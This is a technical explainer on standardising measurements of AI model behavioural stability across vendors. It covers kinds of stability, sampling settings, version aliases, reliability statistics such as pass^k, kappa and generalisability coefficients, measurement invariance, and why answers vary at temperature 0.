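# Standardising measurements of AI behavioural stability across models and vendors

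## What behavioural stability is and how it is measured

Behavioural stability is the degree to which an AI model acts the same way when nothing that should matter has changed. For example, a stable model behaves the same way when someone repeats a request, rewords it, sends it through a different company's servers, or sends it again six months later. Measuring stability would help buyers choose between models and help researchers check whether a new release behaves like the old one. Such measurements exist, but they are hard to compare because each depends on the tester's method as well as the model.

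In an invented but ordinary case, a team in Leeds and a team in Lyon both test Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in early June 2026. Each team asks it the same 200 questions ten times. The Leeds team reports 90 per cent consistency, and the Lyon team reports 80 per cent.

The Leeds team calls Anthropic's own service. Its script sets the temperature to 0 to make answers less random, but the service returns an error, so the team deletes the line. A developer describes this error in the forum post *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?* The Lyon team uses OpenRouter, an intermediary that forwards requests to many companies' models. Its script requests temperature 0 and high reasoning effort, which should make the model think for longer before it answers. OpenRouter ignores the temperature setting for this model, and until June 22, 2026 it also ignored the effort setting.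 The Lyon team's write-up therefore lists two settings that never reached the model. If the team runs the same script in July, the effort setting will take effect.

The provider and the settings already differ, and a rerun would be on a different date. The prompts may differ too, if one team added "answer in one word". Each team may use its own test software, which puts different text around every question. Leeds may grade by comparing strings of characters, while Lyon uses another model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. The teams may also use different statistics, so they could report different figures from identical transcripts. When nine of ten answers to a question agree, the most common answer has a share of 90 per cent, but only 80 per cent of the possible pairs match (36 of 45).

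### Four kinds of stability

A claim of stability is incomplete until it names the change that the behaviour survived.

| Kind | What changes between answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat-run stability | Nothing: identical request, identical settings | The model gives the same verdict on a contract clause ten times out of ten |
| Rewording stability | Wording, format or order | The model picks the same treatment after options B and C swap places |
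| Conversational stability | Earlier turns, personas, pushback | The model keeps a correct sum after the user replies "I don't think so" |
| Stability over time | The date, under the same service name | A moderation tool flags the same comments in March and in September |

Other papers use different names for repeat-run and rewording stability. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) calls them "sampling stability" and "perturbation stability" respectively. It bases them on two concepts from psychometrics, the discipline that designs tests for people. Test-retest reliability means that the same test gives the same result twice, and parallel-forms reliability means that two versions of a test agree. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "consistency"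 for agreement between repeated runs. It uses "robustness" for stability under both rewording and faults in the surrounding software. The meaning of "drift" also varies. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, uses "baseline drift" for variation between repeats of one prompt, whereas *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) uses "drift" for change over time.

None of the four kinds of stability depends on accuracy. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia in all 100 runs has perfect repeat-run stability, even though the answer is wrong. Testers can therefore measure stability on questions that have no right answer, such as which brand to recommend. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of everyday decisions, makes claims about stability but not about whether the answers are better.

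Two agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) can be equally accurate but differ greatly in stability. Princeton University's researchers contrast an agent that always fails on the same tasks with one that fails on different tasks each time. For example, agent A might solve the same 70 tasks out of 100 on every run, while agent B has a 70 per cent chance of solving each task on every run. Both average 70 per cent, but two runs of A always agree, while two runs of B agree on a given task only 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). An operator can route the 30 tasks A fails to a person, but can't do the same for B because its failures change from run to run.

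A changed answer can also be the right one. A model that has just given a dose of paracetamol ought to revise it once the user mentions liver disease, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* praises GPT-6 Astra for this kind of responsiveness, because it "changes course when asked". Every stability test therefore depends on a prior, disputable judgement about which changes to the input ought not to matter. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* writes of "seemingly irrelevant" details, and "seemingly" is apt because such details can turn out to matter. "Is this safe?" and "Is this dangerous?" request the same information, yet a careful adviser might hear a different worry in each. Pushback is even harder to judge, because "Are you sure?" adds almost no information while "the latest census gives another figure" may add a good deal. A test that marks every revision as a failure would reward models for keeping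 an answer they should have changed.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on all the text so far. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. A different draw early in an answer can change everything after it.

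Before drawing each token, the software raises the probability of every candidate to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the next token is "yes" with probability 0.6, "no" with 0.3 and "maybe" with 0.1. At T = 1 these probabilities stay the same, and two independent runs of the same model on the same question produce the same token 46 per cent of the time. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and the two runs match 65 per cent of the time. As T approaches 0, the chance of drawing the most probable token approaches 1. For Claude models on Amazon's Bedrock service, AWS's *Request and Response* gives a range from 0 to 1 and a default of 1, so a tester who leaves the setting alone gets the most random sampling in that range.

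Another setting, top-p, restricts sampling to the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of p. Temperature and top-p are called decoding settings. Many recent models also write out reasoning before the visible answer, and a reasoning-effort setting controls how much. Nicholson notes that identical prompts do not always give identical outputs, even when every setting is held constant. Part of the variation comes from the system that runs the model.

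### Vendors, providers and version names

A vendor trains and releases a model. A provider, which may also be the vendor, runs the model and sells access to it. An endpoint is the network address at which one provider serves one named model. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list five routes to Claude Opus 5.5, launched on September 22, 2026: Anthropic's own interface, two on Amazon's cloud, one on Google's and one on Microsoft's. These routes do not all accept the same requests. For example, an older tool for operating a computer returns an error on Anthropic's own interface and on Google Cloud but still works on Amazon Bedrock.

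A model's name doesn't always show whether its version is fixed. A snapshot is one particular version of a model, traditionally with a date in its name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes snapshots as a way to lock in a version so that behaviour stays consistent. An alias is a name whose underlying version can change. In Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` is a snapshot and `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the newest snapshot of that model. But `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot despite having no date, because Anthropic stopped putting dates in names with that generation. OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra lists a single undated name under a joint heading for snapshots and aliases, so it is unclear whether that name is a snapshot or an alias.

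Vendors often change the model behind some aliases. OpenAI's *Changelog* records updates to `chat-latest`, the alias for the model currently used in ChatGPT, on August 6 and October 7, 2026. A tester who used that alias in July and again in late October probably tested different models. Using a snapshot avoids this problem, but behaviour can still change slightly. Anthropic keeps the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) constant for each name, but warns that updates to the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour.

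### The parts of a measurement protocol

A protocol is everything a tester fixes in a measurement. The tester first chooses the items (the questions or tasks) and decides whether they should show what the model can do or what it tends to do (its propensity). To compare models from different vendors, *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) builds each study on a frozen, public stimulus that runs identically on every model.

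Next, the tester decides what to repeat. *Measured or Real?* (2026) distinguishes units, such as benchmark items, from replicates, which are the repeated measurements of each unit that the tester averages. The choice of replicate determines which kind of stability the study can detect. *Measured or Real?* assumes that rerunning a prompt gives identical answers, so its replicates combine different wordings of the instructions with different orders of the answer options. This design measures rewording stability. If answers also vary between runs, as they commonly do on hosted services, a study needs several wordings and several runs of each to separate the two sources of variation.

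A full record of the prompt and settings covers the exact text sent, including any standing instructions, and the model name, provider, endpoint, date, decoding settings and reasoning effort. For an agent, it also covers the state of the files or websites the agent works on and the scaffold, which is the program that supplies tools, memory and repeated turns. The record should also give the number of runs. Researchers at Princeton University run each task five times and argue that repetition should be a basic requirement of a protocol, whereas the draft guidance treats it mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

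Software called an evaluation harness now sends the items and collects the answers, and harnesses differ in how they handle small details. If a request times out, one harness may retry it while another records a wrong answer. When responses are slow enough to cause more timeouts, the second harness will make the model look less stable, even though the model's behaviour has not changed.

A grader then scores each answer. Parikh uses one of three methods, depending on how much interpretation the behaviour needs. If the prompt restricts the reply to a fixed form, an exact match is enough. For free text, model graders apply a codebook, and Parikh reports how well they agree with a human coder on each code. For agents, an instrumented environment records what the agent did, independently of the agent's own account. Model graders can also be unstable. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public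 sector, distinguishes within-judge stability (whether one grider repeats its own scores) from inter-judge agreement (whether different graders give consistent scores). A grader that scores inconsistently can make a stable model look unstable, and one that treats loose paraphrases as equal can hide variation that a user would notice.

The last step turns the graded answers into a score. *The Dice Roll Method* points out that the statistics available for this come from several traditions. The coefficient of variation divides the standard deviation by the mean, and the Gini coefficient, better known from studies of income, measures how concentrated a distribution is. These statistics capture different aspects of stability, so each score should be reported with the name of the statistic used.

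### Repeatability, reproducibility and reliability

Metrology, the science of measurement, has long had terms for how closely repeated measurements agree under different conditions. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains this vocabulary. JCGM's *repeatability condition of measurement* describes repeat measurements made over a short time with the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location. Under JCGM's reproducibility condition, the locations, operators and measuring systems differ, and *measurement reproducibility* defines reproducibility as precision under that condition. AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility* describes a case in between, called intermediate precision, where the procedure and place stay the same but the measurements are spread over a long time, as when a team reruns its own test after six months.

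The international standard ISO 5725 puts the relation into a formula, which *Statistical evaluation of measurement precision in linear dose-response relationships via interlaboratory studies* (2026) sets out:

σ_R² = σ_L² + σ_r²

Here σ_r² is the variance within a laboratory, σ_L² the variance between laboratories, and σ_R² the reproducibility variance. Suppose a stability score has a standard deviation of 2 points within a laboratory and 6 points between laboratories. The reproducibility standard deviation is then √(4 + 36), or about 6.3 points. A laboratory that calculated its error bar from its own reruns alone would make it about a third of the proper size.

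Computer scientists use these words differently from metrologists. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) quotes the Association for Computing Machinery, which applies "reproducibility" to work by a different team with the same measuring system. If the measuring system also changes, the association calls it "replicability", which is roughly what metrologists mean by reproducibility. To avoid confusion, a specification should state which conditions changed and which did not, as a note in JCGM's entry recommends.

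In AI testing, repeat-run stability is easy to confuse with repeatability and reproducibility, but it describes the model, whereas they describe the score. If ten laboratories all find that a model agrees with itself 60 per cent of the time, the model is unstable but the measurement is highly reproducible. Chemists can usually assume that their sample does not change and attribute the spread in results to the instrument, but in tests of language models, the model and the grader may both vary.

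Reliability is a broader concept still. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the institute is now revising, takes its definition from ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022: the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", for a given period under given conditions. Because the item must perform "as required", reliability includes correctness. A consistently wrong model is therefore not reliable, but a model that explains a refund policy correctly in different words each time may well be. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, ask that any claim of reliability come with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence. They add that the evidence may no longer hold when a prompt, a tool or the model changes.

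A common protocol across vendors faces three obstacles: controls differ, some changes are unannounced, and test software varies. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom temperature or top-p, and according to Anthropic, the same settings can trigger an error on Claude Haiku 5.5. Both vendors offer a reasoning effort setting, but its levels vary even within one model family. GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, has a "none" level that GPT-6.1 Sol lacks. Google calls its setting `thinking_level`, and in a forum report, *reasoning_effort*, a user says Gemini 3 Flash rejected a level they had found in the documentation. Vendors do announce some changes. Anthropic's *Release Notes* record that the default top-p for all models changed from 0.999 to 0.99. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed an image fault in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna without renaming the models, and advised customers with image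 inputs to rerun their evaluations. When a vendor updates its serving system without notice, customers have to infer the change from odd results. Two test harnesses can also put different text around the same question and extract the answer by different rules, so someone who has only the final scores cannot tell whether a difference comes from the harnesses or the models.

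## What the statistics of a comparable score require

Two teams that use the same settings, prompts and software can still publish stability scores that are not comparable, because the usual statistics measure different things. Agents A and B from the earlier example both average 70 per cent, but agreement between runs is 1.00 for A and 0.58 for B. In general, if an agent solves a task with probability p, two independent runs agree on that task with probability p² + (1 − p)².

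### Success in every run

An operator may care more about whether the agent will succeed every time than about agreement. Pass^k measures this as the share of tasks that an agent solves in all k runs. Over five runs, A scores 70 per cent and B about 17 per cent (0.7⁵ = 0.168). The similarly named pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k runs succeeds, and B scores 99.8 per cent on it over five runs.

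Two pass^k figures are comparable only if k is the same. Suppose agent C solves each task with probability 0.95. Its pass^5 is 77 per cent, which beats A's 70 per cent even though nobody can predict where C will fail. At k = 7, C drops to 69.8 per cent and falls behind A. A tester with more than k runs of a task should estimate pass^k as the share of k-run subsets that contain only successes, which is unbiased. If an agent solves a task in 8 of 10 runs, the estimate for k = 5 is 56 of 252 subsets, or 22 per cent. Raising the observed success rate to the power k instead gives 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, which is too high.

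pass^k also treats a task that always fails like a task that fails once in five runs. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) keeps these cases apart by sorting tasks into consistently solved, inconsistently solved and never solved. To compare two versions of an agent, it uses McNemar's test, which considers only the tasks that gained or lost consistent success. If an update gains 4 such tasks and loses 12, the test statistic is (12 − 4)²/(12 + 4) = 4, just over the 3.84 that marks significance at the 5 per cent level. A Wilcoxon test on the number of successes per task complements this, because it also registers a task that goes from one success in five to four.

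### Correcting agreement for chance

C's errors are as random as B's, yet two runs of C agree on 90.5 per cent of tasks (0.9025 + 0.0025), because C succeeds both times on most tasks. Raw agreement therefore rises with accuracy even when the errors stay random. A buyer who ranks agents by raw agreement is partly ranking them by accuracy.

To correct for this, a tester works out how often two runs would agree if the agent's successes fell on tasks at random. With an average success rate of p̄, this chance agreement is Aₑ = p̄² + (1 − p̄)². If Aₒ is the observed agreement, the corrected score is

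κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the largest value the numerator could take. Researchers use kappa statistics of the same form to report agreement between human coders. Because p² + (1 − p)² equals 1 − 2p(1 − p), the formula reduces to

κ = 1 − [average of p(1 − p) over all tasks] / [p̄(1 − p̄)]

The fraction is the share of all variation in outcomes that comes from reruns, and κ is what remains.

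| Agent | Accuracy | Agreement | pass^5 | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always fails the same tasks | 70% | 1.00 | 70% | 1.00 |
| B: fails at random | 70% | 0.58 | 17% | 0 |
| C: fails at random, but rarely | 95% | 0.905 | 77% | 0 |

The scores depend on the correction used. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) averages (2p − 1)² over tasks, which fixes chance agreement at one half regardless of accuracy. With this correction, B would score 0.16 and C 0.81.

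κ is undefined when every run of every task ends the same way. Observed and chance agreement are then both 1, and the formula divides zero by zero. An agent that never fails has no κ, and neither does a moderation model that labels every comment "allowed". Close to that limit κ exists but depends on very few tasks. An agent that always solves 99 tasks out of 100 and solves the last one half the time has a raw agreement of 0.995 and a κ of about 0.50. If it always failed that last task, κ would be 1. Safety tests often fall in this region, since most models give an acceptable answer to most items.

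The same correction works for questions without a right answer. Chance agreement is then the sum of the squares of each answer's share of the model's responses. It is 0.25 for a model that uses four options equally often, and at least 0.81 for a model that picks one option 90 per cent of the time.

### Where the variation comes from

Agreement between reruns covers only one source of variation. A test across vendors has several, and a variance decomposition estimates how much each contributes. In a simple form, each score is a sum:

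score = overall mean + model + item + prompt version + model × item + run

The model term is the average difference between models. The item term covers questions that are hard for every model, and the prompt term covers wordings that raise or lower all scores. The run term is the variation between repeated runs of an identical request. The model-by-item interaction covers questions that are hard for some models but not others. If one model fails the geography questions and another fails the arithmetic questions, they can have the same average score, but adding more arithmetic questions will put the first model ahead.

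*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) fits a fuller version of this sum to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that measures capability rather than stability. Differences between items account for about 80 per cent of the uncertainty in the average score, the interaction of model with item for 10.5 per cent, the choice of model for 6.7 per cent and everything to do with prompt wording for 2.7 per cent. On AILuminate, a safety test in which model graders decide whether an answer is acceptable, the choice of grader accounts for 43.8 per cent and its interactions with items and prompts for another 29 per cent. Prompt wording on its own accounts for less than half a per cent.

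These shares matter because more data reduces only the part of the error that it averages over. Suppose that changing the prompt version shifts a model's score with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that rerunning the whole test shifts it with a standard deviation of 6 points. If a tester runs the test 36 times with one prompt version, the standard error is √(9/1 + 36/36), or about 3.2 points, and further runs cannot bring it below 3. Running six prompt versions six times each also takes 36 runs, but reduces the standard error to √(9/6 + 36/36), or about 1.6 points.

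If testers ignore this, their error bars will be too small. In Messing's safety and ideology applications, the conventional standard errors were 53 to 70 per cent smaller than the corrected ones. On AILuminate, three prompt versions and three graders with no repeats would cut the standard error by 49 per cent at nine times the original cost. Five prompt versions, three graders and eight repeats would cut it by only 5 per cent more, at 120 times the cost. Repeats are therefore usually a poor use of the budget for estimating an average score, but they are needed for measuring repeat-run stability, where the run term is the quantity being estimated. Messing finds that run-to-run variation is large for individual safety items and nearly vanishes from the average only because the formula divides it by the total number of answers.

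Variance shares depend on the test design as well as the models tested. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) analysed 12,933 answers about brands in eight languages. Query language accounted for 26.49 per cent of the variance with English included and 5.07 per cent without it. An automated classifier had scored 36 per cent of the English answers as negative, compared with less than 1 per cent of the others. The classifier was trained on tweets, and English was the only one of the eight languages in its documented sentiment training. The models may have answered differently in English, or the classifier may have scored English differently, and the variance decomposition can't separate these two effects.

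### The generalisability coefficient

Generalisability theory, which Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in educational measurement*, place alongside classical test theory and item response theory, turns variance components into a decision about how many measurements to take. For repeated runs it needs two numbers. One is the true variance, meaning how much the long-run averages of the questions differ from each other. The other is the run variance, meaning how much answers to one question differ between runs. Averaging n runs divides the run variance by n, so the share of variance in the averages that reflects real differences is

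G(n) = true variance / (true variance + run variance / n) = nk / (1 + nk)

where k is the true variance divided by the run variance. A value of 1 means that the averages separate the questions perfectly, and 0 means that they contain only noise. For outcomes that are simply right or wrong, G(1) is the same as κ. An agent with a κ of 0.5 has k = 1, so five runs give G = 5/6, or about 0.83.

*The Dice Roll Method* applies this to the number of brands a model names in answer to a shopping question. A corrected version has withdrawn the first version's G values and the run tiers derived from them, because the values came from synthetic data that had replaced the real answers in the analysis. The withdrawn values were 0.58, 0.74 and 0.81 for 5, 10 and 15 runs, which correspond to k of about 0.28 (for five runs, 1.4/2.4 = 0.58). The tiers were fixed, from 5–7 runs for exploratory work to 15–20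 for rigorous work.

The recalculated values show why a fixed number of runs was never likely to work:

| Data | True variance | Run variance | k | G at 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 different questions, three models | 0.414 | 0.080 | 5.2 | 0.96 |
| Five versions of one gift question, Gemini | 0.006 | 0.082 | 0.07 | 0.27 |

The two rows have almost the same run variance but differ in how much the brand count varies between questions. The 250 questions about different industries produce very different counts, so one run is enough to tell them apart, while the five versions of one question produce nearly the same count. G is therefore not a stability score for a model, and a vendor could raise it by choosing more varied questions.

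The corrected paper recommends a pilot of about ten runs to estimate both variances for the comparison of interest. The tester then sets n = 4/k for a G of 0.80, or 9/k for 0.90. The paper tested this rule on three datasets collected by other teams: political questions to ChatGPT under different personas, political-orientation tests on 24 models, and benchmark accuracy at temperature 0, which is a capability measure. Predictions from the first ten runs came within 0.05 of the observed reliability in 37 of 39 cases. The fixed tiers failed because they implied a G below 0.80 at five runs everywhere, whereas 22 of the 24 models in the political-orientation data reached 0.80. One of the other two, qwen-14b-chat, had a G of about 0.07.

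The evidence for the rule is good but has limits. None of the three outside datasets concerns brands, all the brand data come from the author's own research group, and he heads a company that sells a product based on the method. The rule can also fail to establish how many runs are needed. The gift question had the recommended ten runs per version, but with only five versions, the 95 per cent interval for G at five runs was 0.00 to 0.52. The estimate of 56 runs for a G of 0.80 had a lower bound of 19 and no finite upper bound. A pilot therefore needs enough different questions or wordings as well as enough runs.

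G also doesn't show whether a test can detect a difference between two conditions, such as two vendors' answers to one prompt. In the paper's simulations, a standard rank test with five runs per condition detected a large difference only 15 to 19 per cent of the time. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time took 15 to 25 runs. Pooling several prompts reduces the number of runs needed, but the result then describes the whole set of prompts.

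### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

A score also needs a stated target. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes two targets for accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in a test, and generalised accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions.

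Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy can have the same estimate but very different standard errors. Suppose agents A and B each run 100 tasks five times, and both score about 70 per cent. A gets the same result every time it repeats a task, so its benchmark accuracy has no run-to-run error. But a new set of 100 similar tasks might contain more or fewer that A can solve, so its generalised accuracy has a standard error of √(0.21/100), or 4.6 points. B has the same chance of solving every task, so new tasks add no uncertainty. Its standard error is √(0.21/500), or 2.0 points, for both kinds of accuracy. Reducing A's standard error would require more tasks, whereas B's would also fall with more runs of the same tasks.

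The usual standard error is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. NIST finds that this gives valid confidence intervals for generalised accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy, because it counts variation in question difficulty as uncertainty even when the questions are fixed. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population of questions it represents.

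The report recommends considering generalised linear mixed models. For answers marked right or wrong, a mixed model adds a term for the AI model's ability to a term for the question's difficulty, then converts the sum into a probability of success. It treats the questions as a random sample from a larger population, so it can estimate generalised accuracy together with how much difficulty varies across that population. Keller and colleagues tried this on simulated data and on results from 22 frontier models on three capability benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The mixed models' estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to simple averages, with narrower intervals. Mixed models rely on more assumptions, some of which analysts can check against the data.

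The statistical models also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Some of the tested models averaged roughly 83 per cent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table" (word problems about small tables) and "Formal Fallacies" (judging whether arguments are valid). Results on individual questions were more consistent on the penguin task than on the fallacies task, and the penguin questions differed more from each other. The average does not show this difference, which is the same kind that separates A from B.

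NIST's report is about accuracy, but its distinction also applies to stability. An AI model may be 90 per cent consistent on 200 particular questions and less consistent on others like them. The statistical method applies to stability too. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) fits mixed models to the consistency of answers as well as their accuracy. Each mixed model includes a separate baseline for every prompt, so repeated answers to one prompt do not count as independent evidence.

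A tester may want scores to generalise across benchmarks and scaffolds as well as across questions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) examines whether five models would keep their relative positions on safety scores if the benchmark and scaffold both changed. With four benchmarks and four scaffolds, the generalisability coefficient is 0.251. The interaction of model with benchmark makes up about 59 per cent of the random variance, so which model looks safest depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. Tripling the benchmarks and doubling the scaffolds is projected to raise the coefficient only to 0.51. Because only five models were tested, the estimate is very uncertain (95 per cent interval 0.000 to 0.879).

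### Measurement invariance

All these calculations assume that a question measures the same thing in every model. Psychometricians call this property measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) defines it as

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the set of answers, ξ is the trait the test should measure, and g is the respondent's group. The equation means that respondents with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of answers, whatever their group. If the groups are two vendors' model families, equally cautious models should produce the same distribution of answers to a questionnaire about caution.

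Identical prompts do not guarantee comparable scores. Suppose models taking a test of caution rate their agreement, from 1 to 5, with statements such as "I would advise the user to consult a professional". One vendor may have trained its models to recommend a professional almost automatically, so they rate this statement a point higher than another vendor's equally cautious models. The gap reflects that training rather than a difference in caution.

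The standard test is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. It describes the answer to each item as

answer = intercept + loading × trait + noise

The loading is how strongly the answer follows the trait, and the intercept is the expected answer when the trait is at zero. The analyst fits this model to both groups at once and adds restrictions step by step, as *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025) does in a study of water and energy conservation:

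| Level | What must match between groups | What an analyst can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which trait | Only the general structure |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How strongly the trait relates to other things |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average levels of the trait |

If a restriction makes the model fit the data clearly worse, invariance fails at that level. The nudging study accepts a level when none of three fit indices changes by more than 0.01. The reflex to recommend professionals would change an intercept, so a caution test could pass at the metric level and fail at the scalar level. *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* (2017) found this pattern in people. Its motivation questionnaire had the same loadings across groups, but some intercepts differed. Analysts can still compare averages under partial scalar invariance if at least two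 items per trait have matching intercepts.

Comparing how cautious two models are on average requires scalar invariance. Matching loadings may be enough to compare how far each model moves from its own baseline when someone rewords the questions, because any constant difference in intercepts cancels out as long as the rewording doesn't change the intercepts.

Language models often fail to meet even the first requirement. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) could not run the multi-group test on its personality questionnaires, because no model's answers fitted the structure that researchers use for people. That result concerns models from 2023, but applying the method today is also difficult because factor analysis needs many respondents with different levels of the trait, and a thousand runs of one model differ mainly through random sampling. A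 tester would first have to decide whether to treat runs, personas, model versions or whole models as the respondents, and each choice would test a different kind of invariance.

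## Experiments that repeat the same request

Hosted services often return different answers to identical requests even when the temperature is set to 0, which removes the random draw of tokens and so should make the answers identical.

### Why answers differ at temperature 0

In September 2025, Horace He explained why the same request can produce different answers in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article published by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Computers store a language model's numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, then adds another 4 and gets 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Horace He added the same eight numbers in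 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

A graphics processor (GPU) has many cores working at once, but the software that computes a model's answer normally avoids having each core add its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes. That kind of addition would make the order depend on which core is fastest, which is how many developers explain the changing order. When He multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the result was identical every time.

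The order of the additions depends instead on the size of the batch, which is the group of requests that a server processes together. In a large batch, each core can take one row of numbers and add it up from start to finish. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits a row between several cores and adds up their subtotals. This changes the order and therefore the rounding. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so one customer's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service, even though no content passes between their requests.

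These rounding differences are tiny and usually change nothing. They matter when two tokens are almost equally probable, because a small shift can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

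How stable the model looks in this experiment depends on what the grader compares. Two answers picked at random match word for word less than 8 per cent of the time, but they make the same choice at the 103rd token 98 per cent of the time. Both versions of the birthplace are correct, so a grader that checks only that fact would mark every answer correct.

He's remedy is to keep the order of addition the same whatever the batch size. One of the calculations he changed is attention, in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones. Standard software might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250 to occupy four cores, and into a different number of parts under a different load. He fixes the size of each part at 256, so 1,000 tokens always split into three parts of 256 and one of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

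The remedy makes the server slower. On one GPU, a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short answers with standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. After He improved the attention code, it took 42 seconds, about 60 per cent longer than with standard software, and He attributes much of the slowdown to unoptimised code. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, built on the same method.

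Customers of a hosted service can't apply this remedy themselves, because the provider controls the software. The remedy also guarantees identical answers only on one combination of hardware and software, so two providers could each give repeatable answers and still differ from each other.

The timing of requests is therefore part of the test protocol. Ten copies of a request sent in one burst may be processed in the same batch with the same rounding, while ten copies spread over a day will run under different server loads. The same model on the same server could therefore look more stable when tested in a burst.

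### Repeated prompts on a served and a local model

The experiment by He used a single prompt, while Nicholson used many to compare gpt-4o-mini, which runs on OpenAI's servers, with llama3.1-8b, a small open model that ran locally on one GPU. The main set had 100 prompts in five categories: loosely specified summaries, loosely specified advice, light constraints (such as a haiku about rain), style instructions and hard constraints (such as a translation in exactly two sentences). Nicholson ran each prompt in this set 30 times and each prompt in a smaller set of 25 prompts 20 times, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7.

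The main measure is the unique output fraction, the number of different answers divided by the number of runs. Nicholson calculated it for identical prompts, for slightly reworded prompts, and for a sequence in which each answer became part of the next prompt.

| Model and temperature | Identical prompt | Reworded prompt | Previous answer fed back |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, 0 | 0.240 | 0.572 | 0.200 |
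| llama3.1-8b, 0 | 0.093 | 0.274 | 0.100 |
| gpt-4o-mini, 0.7 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| llama3.1-8b, 0.7 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.973 |

Temperature had a much larger effect than rewording. At 0.7, almost every answer was new, so the measure could no longer distinguish the two models. It counts any difference in wording as a new answer, even one changed adjective in a summary. Nicholson also measured the word overlap between answers to an identical prompt, which for gpt-4o-mini fell from 0.89 at temperature 0 to 0.52 at 0.7.

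The fraction of 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini is the number of different outputs divided by the number of runs. It doesn't show how often the output changes, so it doesn't support Nicholson's interpretation that the model gives a different output about a quarter of the time. For example, seven different answers in 30 runs give a fraction of 0.23. If one answer appeared 24 times and six others once each, 63 per cent of the pairs of runs would match, but only 11 per cent would if the seven answers were spread almost evenly.

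The fraction also depends on the number of runs. A model that always repeats itself scores 0.03 over 30 runs and 0.05 over 20, so the 0.093 for llama3.1-8b represents only two or three different answers per prompt. In He's 1,000 runs, the Qwen model gave 80 different answers, a fraction of 0.08. By this measure, it would look more stable than llama3.1-8b, even though its most common answer made up less than 8 per cent of the total.

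Nicholson chose the five categories to see whether some kinds of prompt vary more, but the paper gives no separate figures for them. Large differences between categories are unlikely, since the fraction had a standard deviation below 0.05 across prompts in every condition. The served model, gpt-4o-mini, varied about two and a half times as much as the local one, llama3.1-8b. The two also differ in vendor and training, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from where they ran. Testing one open model both locally and through a provider would isolate the effect of the provider.

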